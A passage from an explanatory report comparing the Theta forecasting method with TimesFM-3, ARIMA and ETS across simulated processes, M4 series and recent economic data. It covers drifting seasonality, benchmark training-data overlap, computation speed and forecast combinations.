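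On series that return to a fixed mean, Theta starts from the recent level and does not pull its forecasts back towards the mean. In the AR(1) process, a deviation from the mean shrinks by 30% each step. Repeating the latest value gives a typical error only 8% larger than the best possible forecast gives at one step ahead, but 40% larger at 12 steps. Longer histories help ARIMA to estimate the mean and the speed of return. Its MASE on this process fell from 1.49 with 24 observations to 1.27 with 200, while Theta's fell only from 1.68 to 1.58.

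For S-shaped growth, how well the halved slope works depends heavily on when the forecasts start. Without noise, the process rises by about 38 units over the forecast period when the history has 24 observations, and by 27, 8 and almost 0 units at the longer lengths. Half the fitted slope adds about 18, 16, 12 and 7 units at the same lengths, which is far too little while growth is fast, roughly right as it slows, and too much once it has stopped. Theta therefore ranked first at 96 observations largely because of where on the growth curve the forecasts happened to start.

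A sudden jump also distorts the fitted line. In this process the level jumps by 20 units after 70% of the history and then stays roughly flat. With 24 observations, the jump alone gives the fitted line a slope of about 1.05 per step, so Theta adds about 6 units over 12 steps. With 200 observations, Theta adds less than 1 unit, and the error almost disappears.

For intermittent demand, the ranking depends on the error measure. About 70% of the values are zero, and a forecast of zero for every period had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3, Theta or any other method in the study, although a firm that used it would never hold stock. On squared errors, Theta did better than TimesFM-3 at all four lengths, but the simple mean of the history did better than both. Neither Theta nor TimesFM-3 is therefore a good choice for slow-moving spare parts.

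### Why the error grows when the season changes

Theta's worst results came from the process with a drifting seasonal pattern, where each year's pattern starts from the previous year's, so changes accumulate. Theta's fixed seasonal indices reflect an average of past patterns. With a longer history, that average is older and can be further from the current pattern.

A simpler process shows how fast the problem grows. Suppose each month's seasonal effect changes by an independent shock every year. After N years, the gap between the latest effect and the average of all N has a variance of

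(N−1)(2N−1)/(6N)

times the variance of one yearly shock. That is 0.9 after 4 years, 2.2 after 8 and 5.1 after about 17. In the study's process, a change in one year also tends to continue in the next, so the gap grows faster.

In the simulations, Theta's MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 2.91 with 96 and 4.16 with 200. The seasonal naive method, which repeats last year's values, stayed between 1.01 and 1.05, and ARIMA improved from 1.01 to 0.89.

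The high error with only 24 observations has a different cause. R's Theta function adjusts for seasonality only if it has more than two years of data, so it treated these series as non-seasonal. The Python version in the main study very probably did the same, since its error was almost identical (4.15 against 4.14).

With 200 observations, using additive instead of multiplicative seasonal indices lowered Theta's MASE only from 3.95 to 3.83 on a subset of the series. DOTM does not help either, because it uses the same fixed indices. A forecaster who suspects a changing seasonal pattern should either replace the seasonal adjustment or estimate the indices from recent years only, which makes them noisier.

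### M4 and recent economic data

Simulated series may not resemble the ones that firms and governments forecast. The M4 series had stronger trends than the simulated ones, which should suit Theta better. The researchers also tried to predict from similar simulated series whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better on a given M4 series, but their predictions were no better than a constant guess.

They therefore also tested the methods on 1,000 monthly M4 series, using the official 18-month test period. They selected only series with at least 120 observations, so the sample favours methods that benefit from long histories. For the M4 entries, they used the original submissions.

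| Method | OWA | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA (2nd in M4) | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| Smyl's hybrid (1st in M4) | 0.848 | 0.907 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov (6th in M4) | 0.858 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 0.939 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.900 | 0.966 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri (8th in M4) | 0.917 | 0.995 |
| DOTM | 0.922 | 0.996 |
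| Theta | 0.926 | 1.006 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 | 1.092 |

Here Theta's error was about 7% higher than that of TimesFM-3, a much smaller gap than in the worst simulations. In a separate comparison using up to three forecast dates per series, TimesFM-3 was more accurate than Theta on 56.8% of the series. Legaki and Koutsouri's entry was only slightly better than plain Theta in this sample. Since it came eighth overall, its transformation probably helped more on yearly and quarterly series.

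Theta does better against other methods when the history is short. The researchers repeated the test with only the latest 24, 48 or 96 observations of each series. The table gives the MASE, always scaled by the naive error from the full history.

| Method | Full history | Latest 96 | Latest 48 | Latest 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 1.046 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 1.096 |
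| Automatic ETS | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.129 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 1.003 | 1.011 | 1.150 |
| DOTM | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.012 | 1.167 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 | 0.979 | 1.019 | 1.175 |

Theta was slightly more accurate than ARIMA with two or four years of data. With more than four years, Theta's accuracy barely improved, while ARIMA's error fell by another 8%. Theta has few parameters to estimate, so more data soon stops helping, and old data can make its seasonal indices worse.

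A pre-trained model may have seen the M4 data, so the researchers also forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's real training data. Theta had an average MASE of 0.602 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607. ARIMA had the lowest, at 0.540. In a rank test, only seasonal naive was significantly worse than the best method. This is weak evidence that the other methods are equally good, because the sample is small and many economic series move together. TimesFM-3 had a lower median than Theta, 0.426 against 0.479, but a few large errors raised its average. For example, it forecast that the interest rate cuts of 2024 would continue much further than they did.

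### Forecasts 48 steps ahead

The researchers also generated the nine processes again and forecast 48 steps ahead. With S-shaped growth excluded, Theta's error was at worst 4.65 times the best method's over the first 12 steps and 6.27 times over steps 25 to 48. Between the same two ranges, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose from 1.31 to 1.80, while ARIMA's fell from 2.11 to 1.41.

On series with S-shaped growth, the order reversed and Theta was more accurate than TimesFM-3. With 200 observations, the series had levelled off near a value of 200 when the forecasts began, but TimesFM-3 predicted a decline, on average to 128 by the last step. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.73 for Theta and 1.11 for seasonal naive. Two other pre-trained models made the same kind of mistake. Theta also gets a plateau wrong, but its error clearly comes from the fitted line, so a user can predict the error's direction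 and size.

### Public benchmarks and overlap with training data

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are public collections of forecasting tasks that developers use to compare pre-trained models. Both include classical baselines such as automatic ARIMA, automatic ETS and seasonal naive. Google's developers report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks. Such a rank is harder to interpret than a high rank in M3, because the models may have trained on the test data or on closely related series.

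*Foundation or Formula?* cites an audit by Marcel Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets that developers had used to evaluate 22 pre-trained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% with the training data could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

The monthly M4 series, for example, are part of the GIFT-Eval test data, which Google's documented training collection excludes. But the collection also contains synthetic series that Google has not described in detail. The original version of Chronos, another pre-trained model, was trained on the monthly M4 series without their last 18 values, which are the ones to be forecast in the test.

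Classical Theta cannot gain from such overlap because it fits each series separately. Its developers can still gain a smaller advantage by choosing settings on the M3 test data, as they did for several modified versions.

The study generated series from its own processes, so TimesFM-3 could not have memorised them, but it may have seen similar types of series because it trained partly on artificial data. The four other pre-trained models were less consistent than TimesFM-3. At their main settings, their worst ratios ranged from 2.18 to 3.06, compared with 2.22 for ARIMA and 4.69 for Theta.

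### Why forecasters still use Theta

One reason is that Theta is fast. On seasonal series of 96 observations, Theta took 9.1 milliseconds per series on one processor core, ETS took 107 and ARIMA took 2,370. At those speeds, 100,000 series would take about 15 minutes with Theta, 3 hours with ETS and 66 hours with ARIMA. TimesFM-3 needed 25 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, or 47 on an ordinary processor using 12 threads. That is also fast enough for most firms, but Google's licence for the released model forbids commercial use, so a firm would need separate terms or a different model.

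As a benchmark, Theta needs little computation, is easy to reproduce and is harder to beat than a naive forecast. Spiliotis and colleagues call it "a solid benchmark to beat" in their paper on the generalised version. Researchers can also compare a new method with Theta results going back to 2000. Automatic ARIMA and simple combinations now often do better than Theta, so beating Theta alone is weak evidence that a new method is among the best.

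Its place in combinations has a different justification. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues explain that combining works best when the members' errors are not highly correlated, and that simple, robust methods are useful for this even alongside more sophisticated ones. For three unbiased forecasts with equally large errors and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging multiplies the typical error by

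√((1+2ρ)/3)

On the M4 sample, Theta, ETS and ARIMA had an average OWA of 0.906, while their combination scored 0.868, 4% lower. If the formula held exactly, that reduction would correspond to a correlation of about 0.88. Combining methods can therefore improve accuracy even when the methods are rather similar.

A forecast can also improve an average when it is less accurate than the forecast it is combined with. With two forecasts and the same correlation, an equal average beats the better one as long as the other's typical error is no more than about 6% larger. Theta's OWA on the M4 sample was 4% higher than ARIMA's, so Theta was probably still useful in a combination there.

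The drifting seasonal process was far outside that range. With 200 observations, ARIMA alone had a MASE of 0.89, but averaging it with ETS and Theta raised the error to 1.70. Across the simulations, the median of the three forecasts had an average MASE of 1.71, against 1.66 for the mean. Before adding Theta to a combination, a forecaster can check for drifting seasonality by comparing the seasonal pattern of the last few years with the average pattern over the whole history.
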